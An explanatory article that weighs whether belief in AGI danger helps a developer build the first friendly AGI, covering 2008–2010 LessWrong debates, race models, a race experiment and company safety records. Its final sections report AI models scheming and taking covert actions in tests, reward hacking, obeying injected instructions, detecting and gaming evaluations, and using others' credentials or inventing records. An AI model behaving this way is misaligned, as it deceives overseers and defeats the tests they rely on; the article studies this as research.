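# Does believing that AGI is dangerous help or hurt a developer's chance of building the first and friendly one?

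## The argument and the exchange in which it was made

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Some people who want to build one believe that, without special care, it would probably cause a catastrophe. A developer who believes this will put some of its time, money and computing power into making the system safe instead of finishing it sooner. The belief therefore makes the developer's AGI more likely to turn out well but less likely to be first. Researchers and their critics have argued since at least 2008 over which effect matters more.

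An AGI is "friendly" if its actions turn out well for people. The word comes from the debates of the 2000s, and most researchers would now say "aligned" for something close to it. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the word in its work. Reason (2007) reported from one of the institute's conferences that its chief goal was to make sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. The "first" project is the one that builds AGI before any other, and the argument assumes that this AGI determines what happens afterwards.

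### Why the first AGI might settle the future

In most industries a company can arrive second and still do well. People who expect AGI to be different usually point to self-improvement. An AGI that can do all the intellectual work people do can also do AI research, so it can design a better version of itself. That version is a better researcher and can design a still better one, perhaps faster each time. Muehlhauser (2012) found an early form of this idea in a 1949 remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote that machines below a critical level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while each machine above it can build something more complex than itself, and the process can become explosive.

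People in this debate call very rapid self-improvement by an AGI a "hard takeoff", or "foom". Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Singularity Institute, debated how likely this was in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, and the collected posts remain a standard record of the disagreement. If foom happens, a project a few months behind when the front-runner's AGI starts to improve itself may never catch up.

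This holds even if the improvement eventually stops. A LessWrong essay, *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, illustrates the point with figures that its author expects to be wrong by many orders of magnitude. It supposes that a supercomputer running at 10^20 operations per second improves itself to 10^25 and then can improve no further. That might be far too little to work out what humanity as a whole would want, the most ambitious task anyone had proposed for a friendly AI, for which the essay supposes 10^36. It might still be enough to take over every car, satellite and other device that can receive a transmission.

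How much a developer loses by being cautious depends a good deal on how fast the takeoff is. If the first AGI improves slowly, a developer that finishes a year later because of safety work can still have some influence over what happens.

Developers are in a race when each gains by building AGI before the others. Game theorists analyse such a race by looking for its Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. For example, two developers who are level might each be deciding whether to spend a final year on testing. If only one tests, the other wins. If both test or neither does, each has an even chance. If each wants to win badly enough compared with its fear of the added danger, skipping the tests is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both skip. This is an equilibrium because a developer that tested alone would lose. It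 is a bad one because, if both had tested, their odds of winning would have been the same and the winning AGI would have been safer. But if both are frightened enough of an untested AGI, both testing can also be an equilibrium, which is one reason developers' beliefs about the danger matter.

### Goertzel's essay

The argument over how believing that AGI is dangerous affects a developer's chances arose from a quarrel over whether AGI is dangerous. Ben Goertzel, who founded a series of AGI conferences, was building OpenCog, an open-source system that his company Novamente and the Singularity Institute had jointly funded at its start in 2008. He had held the title of director of research at the institute for a while, and in 2010 he was still one of its advisers. When he blogged about OpenCog that autumn, people influenced by the institute filled the comments with hopes that it would fail, so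 that it would not kill everybody.

Goertzel (2010) answered on 29 October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race against its will. He disputed that this outcome was "highly likely", but did not deny that AGI is risky or that in the worst case it could wipe out humanity.

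Since he could find no clear statement of the argument, he put one together from four premises:

1. A mind drawn at random from the space of all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may soon drift into something that has no respect for them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
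4. A hard takeoff from anything but a provably friendly design will very probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel granted that the conclusion follows if one accepts all four. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. Human values seemed robust to him, because they have changed a great deal over history and already exist in many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before a system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He had no strong sense of how likely different outcomes of a takeoff were, and expected to learn this from experiments with early AGI systems.

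He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions, including some about physics that physicists may later revise, and nobody knows how to turn "safe for humans" into a precise mathematical goal. The closest thing he knew of was his own design, GOLEM, which needed far too much computing power to be practical. He proposed instead to build modest early systems (artificial toddlers, robot butlers, helpers for scientists), study their ethics along with their cognition, and use the resulting theory to decide whether to go further or pause.

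Goertzel wrote in the essay that someone who fully accepts the Scary Idea should neither work on practical AGI projects nor publish theory about how to build AGI, and should look for a provably friendly design instead. He said this was why the institute's own researchers were doing no practical AGI work. In that strict form, the belief takes a developer out of the race, which hurts its chances far more than some months of delay would. Goertzel was sure that the race would go on regardless.

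Few people who believe AGI is dangerous need to wait for a complete proof before building it. A post on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of the institute's following gathered, linked to the essay under a title beginning *Ben Goertzel* (2010). In the long thread that followed, one participant agreed that a complete proof was out of reach, since nobody has managed a formal proof for anything nearly so complex, but said there were many options between waiting for a proof and building an AI in the hope that it works out. The delay therefore depends on how careful a developer chooses to be.

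### The exchange on LessWrong

Elsewhere in the discussion, people disputed a 1% estimate of the danger. One commenter thought it a hundred to a thousand times too high. Someone else replied that the harm assigned to the disaster was a thousand to ten thousand times too low. The first commenter then argued that, whatever the size of the danger, believing in it has consequences for the believer, including making a less worried rival more likely to win.

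The commenter had a particular rival in mind. They said they would be willing to create an AGI even if it might destroy all humans, themselves included. They ranked that outcome last of three but accepted the risk, much as parents accept the risks of childbirth. The other participant objected that this childbirth could kill the whole human race, and that other people have children too.

The commenter replied that if an AGI will foom, only the first one made matters: "There is no prize for second place." The commenter argued that believing the Scary Idea makes a developer more careful, which makes their AGI more likely to be friendly but less likely to be first. Later in the exchange, the commenter described the value of believing as the benefit of added safety minus the disadvantage of lost speed.

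If every AI researcher in the world believed that AGI is dangerous, they would all slow down together and no careful developer would fall behind. The commenter raised this hope but gave two reasons not to rely on it. First, some researchers knew the argument and did not accept it, as Goertzel's essay had just shown. Second, others might accept it and use it against the people who had persuaded them, because every rival who slows down for safety improves the odds of one who does not. Someone would have to convince them to put the satisfaction of other humans above their own power to shape the future, which the commenter called a hard sell.

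This shook the other participant, who called it the "Really Scary Idea" because it had not occurred to them that anyone would value being first over reducing the risk of disaster. The commenter thought that description slightly off, since such a person wants to define the future and being first is only a means to that. In the commenter's view, people who work to prevent human extinction also want to define the future, and differ only in the future they have in mind. The commenter also recalled, without citing a source, that the Singularity Institute seemed to have begun by wanting to build friendly AI first because it could not trust other people, and only later to have concluded that it could not trust itself to build it correctly.

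The best reply in the thread was that a superintelligence you build and don't want has the same consequences as one that somebody else builds and you don't want. Your own failure might be slightly less bad than a stranger's, but nobody should care much whether an AI fills the universe with paperclips or with tiny smiling faces. This doesn't refute the claim that care slows a developer down, but it changes the value of speed, because a developer gains nothing by winning with an unfriendly AGI. The formula for the trade-off therefore has to multiply the chance of being first by the chance of being friendly. The reply also depends on the assumption that the careful developer's rivals would build something unwanted. If a rival's AGI were likely to be friendly anyway, losing to that rival would do the world little harm.

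The commenter said that the reply told them nothing new, and agreed that work on friendliness has value. But they objected that astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact because they know roughly how many asteroids there are and how they move, while nobody had a good estimate of how much care improves an AGI or how much it reduces a developer's chance of being first. In the commenter's view, assuming that the gain in safety was larger meant favouring a hypothesis that no evidence had singled out. The same lack of estimates weakens the commenter's own conclusion that, for anyone who wants a friendly AGI, the belief "seems counterproductive".

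One commenter on the LessWrong post *Ben Goertzel* pointed out that developers still have to choose between speed and safety after the first AGI exists. On this commenter's account, a self-improving AI designs a successor, checks that the successor shares its values, hands over control and starts again. Spending more time on checks lowers the chance of an error, but the temptation to hurry recurs in every round. If the creators have published the code, or let someone steal it, other people can run the same process with fewer checks. Another commenter doubted the premise of the whole argument, and thought it unlikely that an unnoticed machine in a basement would take over the world within a month.

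### Legg's earlier comment

The part of the argument about speed had appeared two years earlier, in Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He described realizing that a project could follow all the rules of good science, be the best project available, and still kill everyone. He complained that people who want to build AGI are far more afraid of being beaten to it than of making a mistake themselves.

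Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later cofounded DeepMind, replied in the comments. He understood Yudkowsky to mean that he would work out an extremely robust solution to friendliness before building a powerful AGI. Legg thought that a friendliness researcher without a concrete design to work on would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who insisted on that order was unlikely to be the first to build one.

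Yudkowsky replied that friendliness work is AGI research that rules out large parts of the space of possible designs as unstable, rather than a separate module to be finished before the rest. He had also noticed that people who wanted to press ahead had not understood even the basic problems he had worked out, and that they answered his warnings by saying somebody else would build AGI first. He wrote that the requirements for success stay the same when a rival is close. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, wrote that a developer who cannot tell whether a plan will end well has no reason to hurry it.

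Legg did not think this answered his point. He argued that Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, and that it was attempting a harder version of the problem while willing to use fewer of the available methods. It would therefore probably not finish first, and its work would then probably not affect the future of humanity at all. His conclusion holds only if the winning team ignores what the careful team has learned. A later commenter suggested that if Yudkowsky finished a theory of friendliness at about the time somebody else finished an AGI, the two might be combined. In that case, a developer could lose the race and still help to make the first AGI friendly.

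Carl Shulman, who later coauthored a mathematical model of such races, stated the trade-off most exactly. A developer may reason that a rival is more reckless, and that cutting some precautions would improve its own chance of beating that rival enough to outweigh the worse outcome expected if its own project wins. Shulman said that this reasoning "is not wrong", but that it goes wrong when people use it in a biased fashion. A developer who wants to be first anyway could easily have that bias.

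Judging whether the argument holds for a particular project therefore requires several estimates. How much does the care that the belief brings raise the chance that the project's AGI will be friendly? How much time does that care take, and how much does the delay reduce the project's chance of being first, given its lead and its rivals' reactions? How likely is the rival who would win instead to build a friendly AGI? And how likely is the first AGI to settle the future?

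## Writing the trade-off as a formula

Let P be the chance that a project builds the first AGI, and let q be the chance that its AGI is friendly if it comes first. The chance of being first and friendly is then P × q.

Believing that AGI is dangerous makes a developer more careful, which raises q and lowers P. The product goes up if q grows by a larger factor than P shrinks. If care doubles q, the product still goes up as long as the developer keeps more than half of its chance of being first. The LessWrong commenter subtracted the loss of speed from the gain in safety, which gives misleading answers because the same gain in percentage points can raise the product by different factors. Raising q from 10 to 20 percent doubles the product, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent increases it by only an eighth.

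Economists who model AI races multiply the same two probabilities. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) studies how the price of computing power affects such races. Its formula for a player's expected payoff begins with the player's chance of winning multiplied by the chance of a safe outcome if that player wins.

### The constant-chance race

To find out how much P falls, we need a model of the race, and the simplest one comes from work on patents. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) assumes that a firm's investment determines its chance per month of making a discovery, and that this chance stays the same until some firm succeeds. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) also studies races of this kind.

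A project's speed is its chance of finishing in any given month. If four projects each have a speed of 1 percent, the chance that one of them finishes this month is about 4 percent, and each project accounts for a quarter of that. If nobody finishes, the chances are the same next month. So each project has a 25 percent chance of finishing first, whenever the race ends. In general, P is a project's speed divided by the total speed of all the projects, including its own.

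When a project slows down, the total speed of all projects also falls, so the project's share falls by a smaller percentage than its speed. If a project with 25 percent of the total speed slows by 1 percent, the total falls by a quarter of a percent, and the project's share falls by about three quarters of a percent. For a project with 75 percent of the total, the same slowdown lowers its share by only about a quarter of a percent. In general, a 1 percent loss of speed lowers P by about (1 − P) percent.

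The rule follows from the formula for P. If S is the project's speed and R is the combined speed of its rivals, then P = S/(S + R). Differentiating gives (dP/dS) × (S/P) = R/(S + R), which is 1 − P.

The front-runner therefore loses the smallest share of its chance of finishing first by being careful. If a dominant project takes longer, others are still unlikely to finish in the meantime. A small project is much more likely to be beaten during the delay, and loses nearly 1 percent of its chance for every 1 percent of speed it gives up.

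This also gives a test for each precaution. A small precaution is worth taking if it raises q by a percentage greater than (1 − P) times the percentage by which it slows the project. A precaution that slows the project by 2 percent has to raise q by more than 1.5 percent if P is 25 percent, and by more than 0.5 percent if P is 75 percent.

### How much safer the project has to become

Suppose that taking care slows a believer by 20 percent. This figure is only an illustration, and it is higher in other models. In the race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how language models play idealised AI races, a company advances by 1.0 in a round if it works safely and by 1.5 if it doesn't, so care reduces its speed by a third.

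If one of four equal projects slows by 20 percent, its share becomes 0.8 out of 3.8, and P falls from 25 to 21.1 percent. To make up for this, q must rise by a factor of 1.19. For example, a 40 percent chance of being friendly would need to rise to 47.5 percent.

Some projects can't make up the loss. If q was already above 84 percent, even perfect safety, which would raise it to 100 percent, would increase it by less than a factor of 1.19. A developer in that position who accepts this loss to become more careful lowers its chance of being first and friendly.

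The same arithmetic for projects of different sizes gives:

| P without care | P with care | Factor by which q must rise | Care cannot pay if q was already above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 1.24 | 81% |
| 25% | 21.1% | 1.19 | 84% |
| 75% | 70.6% | 1.06 | 94% |

The front-runner loses the most percentage points (4.4, against 1.0 for the smallest project) but the smallest proportion of what it had, and any improvement in q applies to a much larger P.

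More generally, if care slows a project by a fraction c, q must rise by a factor of (1 − cP)/(1 − c) to compensate. If care slows one of four equal projects by a third, as in the game, its q must rise by a factor of 1.38, so care can't improve its chance of building the first and friendly AGI if q was already above 73 percent.

The loss of speed, c, can be smaller than the share of the budget that goes to safety. In Loury's model, extra investment eventually brings diminishing returns, so the last part of a large budget adds relatively little speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models competition between AI companies, assumes that a company must quadruple its research computing power to double its pace. Under that assumption, moving a fifth of this computing power to safety work slows a company by only about 11 percent. One of four equal projects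 would then need q to rise by a factor of 1.09 instead of 1.19.

### If the danger might not be real

Whether care raises q enough depends on how dangerous AGI is. If an AGI built without special care would have turned out well anyway, care slows the project down and barely raises q.

Suppose that if the danger is real, care lifts q from 0.2 to 0.5. If it isn't real, q is 0.95 with or without care. Again there are four equal projects, and care costs one of them 20 percent of its speed. Its chance of being first and friendly is:

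| | Without care | With care |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | 5.0% | 10.5% |
| The danger is not real | 23.75% | 20.0% |

Care raises the developer's chance of building the first and friendly AGI by about 5.5 percentage points if the danger is real and lowers it by 3.75 points if it isn't. On average, care helps if the probability that the danger is real exceeds about 40 percent.

Front-runners should take care at a lower probability of danger than other projects. With the same assumptions about q, a project that starts at P = 75 percent should take care if the danger is more than 17 percent likely, while one that starts at 5 percent should do so only if it is more than 47 percent likely. The threshold also depends heavily on how well care works. If care raised q only from 0.2 to 0.3, the danger would have to be 74 percent likely before the middle project should take care.

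A developer's belief about the danger of AGI changes what the developer does, but not how dangerous AGI is. Suppose the evidence supports a 20 percent chance that the danger is real, but a developer is certain of it and so takes care. The developer would calculate that care raises its chance of building the first AGI and making it friendly from 5 to 10.5 percent, but the evidence implies that care lowers that chance from 20 to about 18 percent. If the evidence instead supports an 80 percent chance that the danger is real, a developer who dismisses the danger has about a 9 percent chance of success, when care would have given it 12 percent.

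So it is no use asking the developer whether believing in the danger helps. A developer who is sure of the danger will set it at 100 percent in the formula and find that the belief helps, while one who is sure there is no danger will set it at zero and find that the belief hurts. Anyone judging the project from outside needs an estimate of the danger that doesn't come from the developer's conviction.

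The formula also ignores what happens when somebody else wins. The payoff in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* accounts for this by subtracting a cost if there is a disaster, whichever player wins. Including that cost strengthens the case for extra care. Suppose the three rivals in the example take no extra care. If the danger is real, the developer's extra care raises the chance that the first AGI is friendly, whoever builds it, from 20 to about 26 percent. If the danger isn't real, that chance is 95 percent either way, so the extra care makes a rival's victory a little more likely but does the world no harm. This holds only if the rivals are about as safe as the developer would have been without the extra care. If they are much more dangerous, losing to them matters a great deal.

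### Errors to avoid

A delay does not necessarily lose the race, even if there is no prize for second place. That slogan is about the value of finishing second, not the chance of it. If one of the four projects, each with a 1 percent chance of finishing per month, stops work for three months to run safety tests, there is about a 9 percent chance that a rival finishes during the pause. Otherwise the race resumes as before. P therefore falls from 25 to about 23 percent, and q has to rise by a factor of about 1.09 to compensate. A six-month pause would lower P to about 21 percent, about the same as working 20 percent more slowly throughout.

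Care also usually lowers P, because it slows a project down. If it didn't, any rise in q would be a gain and there would be nothing to argue about. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that resources are scarce, so a firm that puts more into safety has less for speed and arrives later. If some safety work is also AGI research, as Yudkowsky argued, a project should count only the part that slows it down. Safety would still slow the project in most cases, since computing power used for testing isn't available for training.

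These examples all change one project's speed and leave its rivals' speeds alone, but real rivals may react. If all three rivals also slowed by 20 percent, P would return to 25 percent. If each instead sped up by 10 percent, P would fall to 19.5 percent and q would have to rise by a factor of 1.28 to compensate.

In theory, rivals could either slow down or speed up. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to more safety, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm facing a high enough risk prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. In Gan's model, whether rivals slow down or speed up depends partly on the size of the prize.

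### Races in which one project has a lead

No project can build a lead in the constant-chance race. A project that has worked for ten years is no closer to finishing than one that started this morning at the same speed. The project with P = 75 percent in the examples is therefore three times as fast as all its rivals together, not a year ahead of them. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that such a contest isn't really a race, because no firm can pull ahead. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, called models of this kind "memoryless" and built one in which a firm's chance of success depends on its accumulated knowledge as well as its current work.

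At the other extreme, everyone knows exactly when each project will finish. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a race close to this, based on the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each firm has a score that rises with its capability and falls with its safety precautions, and the firm with the highest score always wins.

Suppose one project will finish in 24 months and the next in 36. The leader can spend up to 12 months on extra care and still be certain to come first. Within that limit P stays at 100 percent, so any rise in q is a net gain, and even a small chance that the danger is real justifies using the time. In the thirteenth month of extra care, P drops to zero. If the two projects were exactly level, either one would lose the race by spending a single extra day on care. Fear of any delay, as expressed in the slogan, is justified only in this situation.

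Leads are rarely this secure. Fudenberg and colleagues found that when a leader is sure to stay ahead, even a tiny lead can make its rival give up. But if firms learn about each other's work only after a delay, the follower may catch up before the leader can respond. A leader that can't see how its rivals are doing therefore can't safely spend its whole lead on care.

Doraszelski gives a real example of a leader being overtaken. When Celera Genomics set out to sequence the human genome in 1998, it was behind the publicly funded Human Genome Project. The project moved its target date up from 2005 to 2003 and worked much faster, but Celera still completed a draft first, in 2000.

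Gan's model lies between the two extremes. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by the same amount, and a full year multiplies them by about 2.5. A company one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level. The prize in this model is commercial and need not go to the first to arrive, but the same rule can stand in for P.

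Under this rule, the leader's one-year lead is valuable, but using it for care lowers P, the leader's chance of being first. If the leader spends all 12 months on care, P falls from 55 to 33 percent, and q must rise by a factor of 1.65 to compensate. If it spends three months, P falls to about 50 percent, and q must rise by a factor of only 1.11. The (1 − P) rule still holds in a new form. Each month of delay lowers P proportionally by about 7.5 percent times (1 − P), so the front-runner still loses a smaller share of its chance than anyone else would.

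Gan chose the 7.5 percent figure, rather than measuring it, so that the companies in the model would race as fast as they do in an assumed scenario. A higher figure brings the race closer to the one with known finishing dates, where the leader can use most of its lead with almost no effect on its chance of winning but loses the race if it uses too much. At zero, timing has no effect on who wins, so taking care doesn't reduce a developer's chance of winning.

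## Estimating how much safer the belief makes a project

Believing that AGI is dangerous can raise q, the chance that a developer's AGI is friendly, only by changing what the developer does. Estimating the increase therefore requires estimating how much extra care the developer takes because of the belief and how much safer that care makes the system. If the developer takes no extra care, the belief doesn't slow the project either, and the chance of being first and friendly doesn't change.

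### An experiment on danger and care

Nobody can assign beliefs to AI companies at random, but in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers as rival companies, told them how dangerous the race was, and observed how they raced. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned a player more points that round. A player who chose it alone earned 2.4 points while the rival earned 0.6. If both chose Unsafe they earned 2 each, and if both chose Safe they earned 1 each. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

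Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which would cost them everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players knew this maximum and saw their own risk on the screen.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 61 points when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 when it is 60 percent and 7 when it is 90 percent.

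The players' behaviour changed much less. They chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time at the lowest risk level, 55.8 percent at the middle one and 56.4 percent at the highest. Raising the risk from the lowest level to the highest therefore slowed the average player by only about 3 percent.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no difference. They also expected people's willingness to gamble, measured separately, to predict who chose Unsafe, and it didn't. In a simple comparison, the 10 percent group chose Unsafe significantly more often than the other two. But the researchers added that group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the others. The difference is not significant in regressions that control for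 nationality and other factors.

The response may be weak partly because players in this game can gain a lot by taking a small risk. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe just once in nine rounds wins outright. Even at the highest level, that choice carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and it raises the player's expected score from 59 points to about 99.

The rival's last move seemed to matter more than the stated danger. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) in a regression that included the player's first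 move, and not significant (p = 0.113) in one that left it out. After a round in which the player chose Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal. Even the effect of the rival's last move narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057) in the preregistered form of the regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout.

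The players also had only a few pounds at stake, and a player who lost the race was safe from the setback. The loser of an AGI race would share in any catastrophe, so a real developer has more reason to care about how dangerous the winner is. Still, the experiment suggests we shouldn't assume that people who know about a danger will be much more careful when they are under pressure from a rival.

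### What AI companies say and what they do

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI voiced support, and that the four companies kept releasing products in the first weeks of October.

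The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is an outside assessment of how careful these companies are. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, so it is not neutral, but a panel of seven researchers and governance experts does the grading. For the July 2026 edition, the panel judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June.

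Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on a four-point scale. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The panel gave its lowest marks for "existential safety", which covers preparation for the kind of catastrophe this debate is about. No company got better than a C−, and most got a D or worse. Fortune (2025) reported only Ds and Fs in this category for the previous edition, so the best companies may have improved slightly.

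If belief reliably produced care, the companies whose leaders worry most would have the best grades. Anthropic's leaders talk about the danger more than most, and the company ranked first. Mistral also fits the pattern, since its leaders, in the reviewers' judgment, consistently play the danger down, and the company ranked last. xAI doesn't fit. Its head, Elon Musk, responded to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right", yet the reviewers had found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. They also wrote that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial behavior or what they wanted from legislators.

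The grades are a rough measure of care. They cover published policies, whistleblower protection and openness as well as work that makes a system safer, but not the time or computing power a company gives up for safety. The reviewers also gave some weight to what leaders say about the danger, so part of the link between belief and care comes from how the grades were set. To judge a particular project, it would be more useful to know how many of its staff and how much of its computing power are devoted to safety, and whether anyone can stop a release.

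### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risks, shows how a company can keep believing in the danger while promising less care. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not meet that condition. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment.

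In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change, and it did not say that it had become less worried. The first reason was that it often can't tell whether a model has become dangerous enough to trigger stricter rules. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies also give ambiguous results, and more powerful models are out by the time the studies finish.

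The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and now put competitiveness and growth first. The third was that one company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

The race also played a part. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, summarises the company's argument that it would fall behind if it slowed down to add safeguards and its rivals did not, and that less responsible developers could take the lead. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would bring heavy burdens or even a pause.

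In place of the pledge, the company promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It kept all its existing safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to begin with strict requirements for stronger future safeguards, which it could relax if competitors did not match them. It now begins with looser requirements, which it will tighten if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

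People disagree about how much the old pledge was worth. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. But he said the company could always revise the policy, and had said it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. One critic replied in the comments that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. They concluded that an honest statement of what the company will do is better than a promise it won't keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to promise less.

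The Future of Life Institute's panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, as Anthropic had.

A weaker pledge doesn't always mean less care. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks to work on safety, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No pledge required the delay. Anthropic also met one of its non-binding goals almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal was an internal method that finds ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The old pledge had some effect too, since Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against dangerous requests.

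Believing that AGI is dangerous evidently leads Anthropic to take some precautions that it can manage on its own. When further precautions would threaten the company's position, the belief also gives it a reason to go ahead without them, because a worse developer might win. An estimate of q for such a company should count the safeguards it already has and those it is funding, and give little weight to what it says it would do in an emergency.

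### Does care make systems safer?

The best evidence that care works comes from studies that measure how often a model misbehaves before and after a change in its training. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained two OpenAI models to reason through written rules against deception before acting. They measured how often the models took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information that matters to the task, in 26 tests that differed from the training. The rate fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini.

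Comparisons between companies also suggest that developers' choices matter. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tests other companies' models for reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. In December 2026 it found rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best grades in the safety index, had the seven lowest rates. The rate for xAI's Grok 4.7 was 50.9 percent.

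This comparison can't isolate the effect of care, because the models differ in size, purpose and much else. The ranking also depends on the test. Google's models were the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material they process, and its Gemini 4 Argon followed them in only 2.3 percent of cases. Developers would do some of this safety work even if they didn't believe in catastrophe, because customers don't want an assistant that cheats or obeys strangers. Only the care that an unworried developer would have skipped counts as an effect of the belief.

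### Why test results are not estimates of q

There are several reasons not to take the fall from 13 to 0.4 percent to mean that care removes 97 percent of the danger.

Models often notice that they are being tested. In the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, models that believed this behaved better, so part of the improvement might disappear in real use. Models can also behave worse in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in a safety test and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

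The test measured whether models respect warnings they come across while working. Models that guessed this succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen told models only that they were in a test, performance did not change significantly. Telling them the test's purpose raised performance if the information was right and lowered it if the information was wrong. The tests were only approximately matched to real cases, but the result means that nobody can correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

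Infobae reports that OpenAI has found each generation of its models to be better at spotting tests than the last. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models do.

Fixed tests also look for problems that researchers already know about, so OpenAI uses AI agents to look for new ones. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records. But their findings depend on the access and resources they get, and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use, as the Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина reported in *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*.

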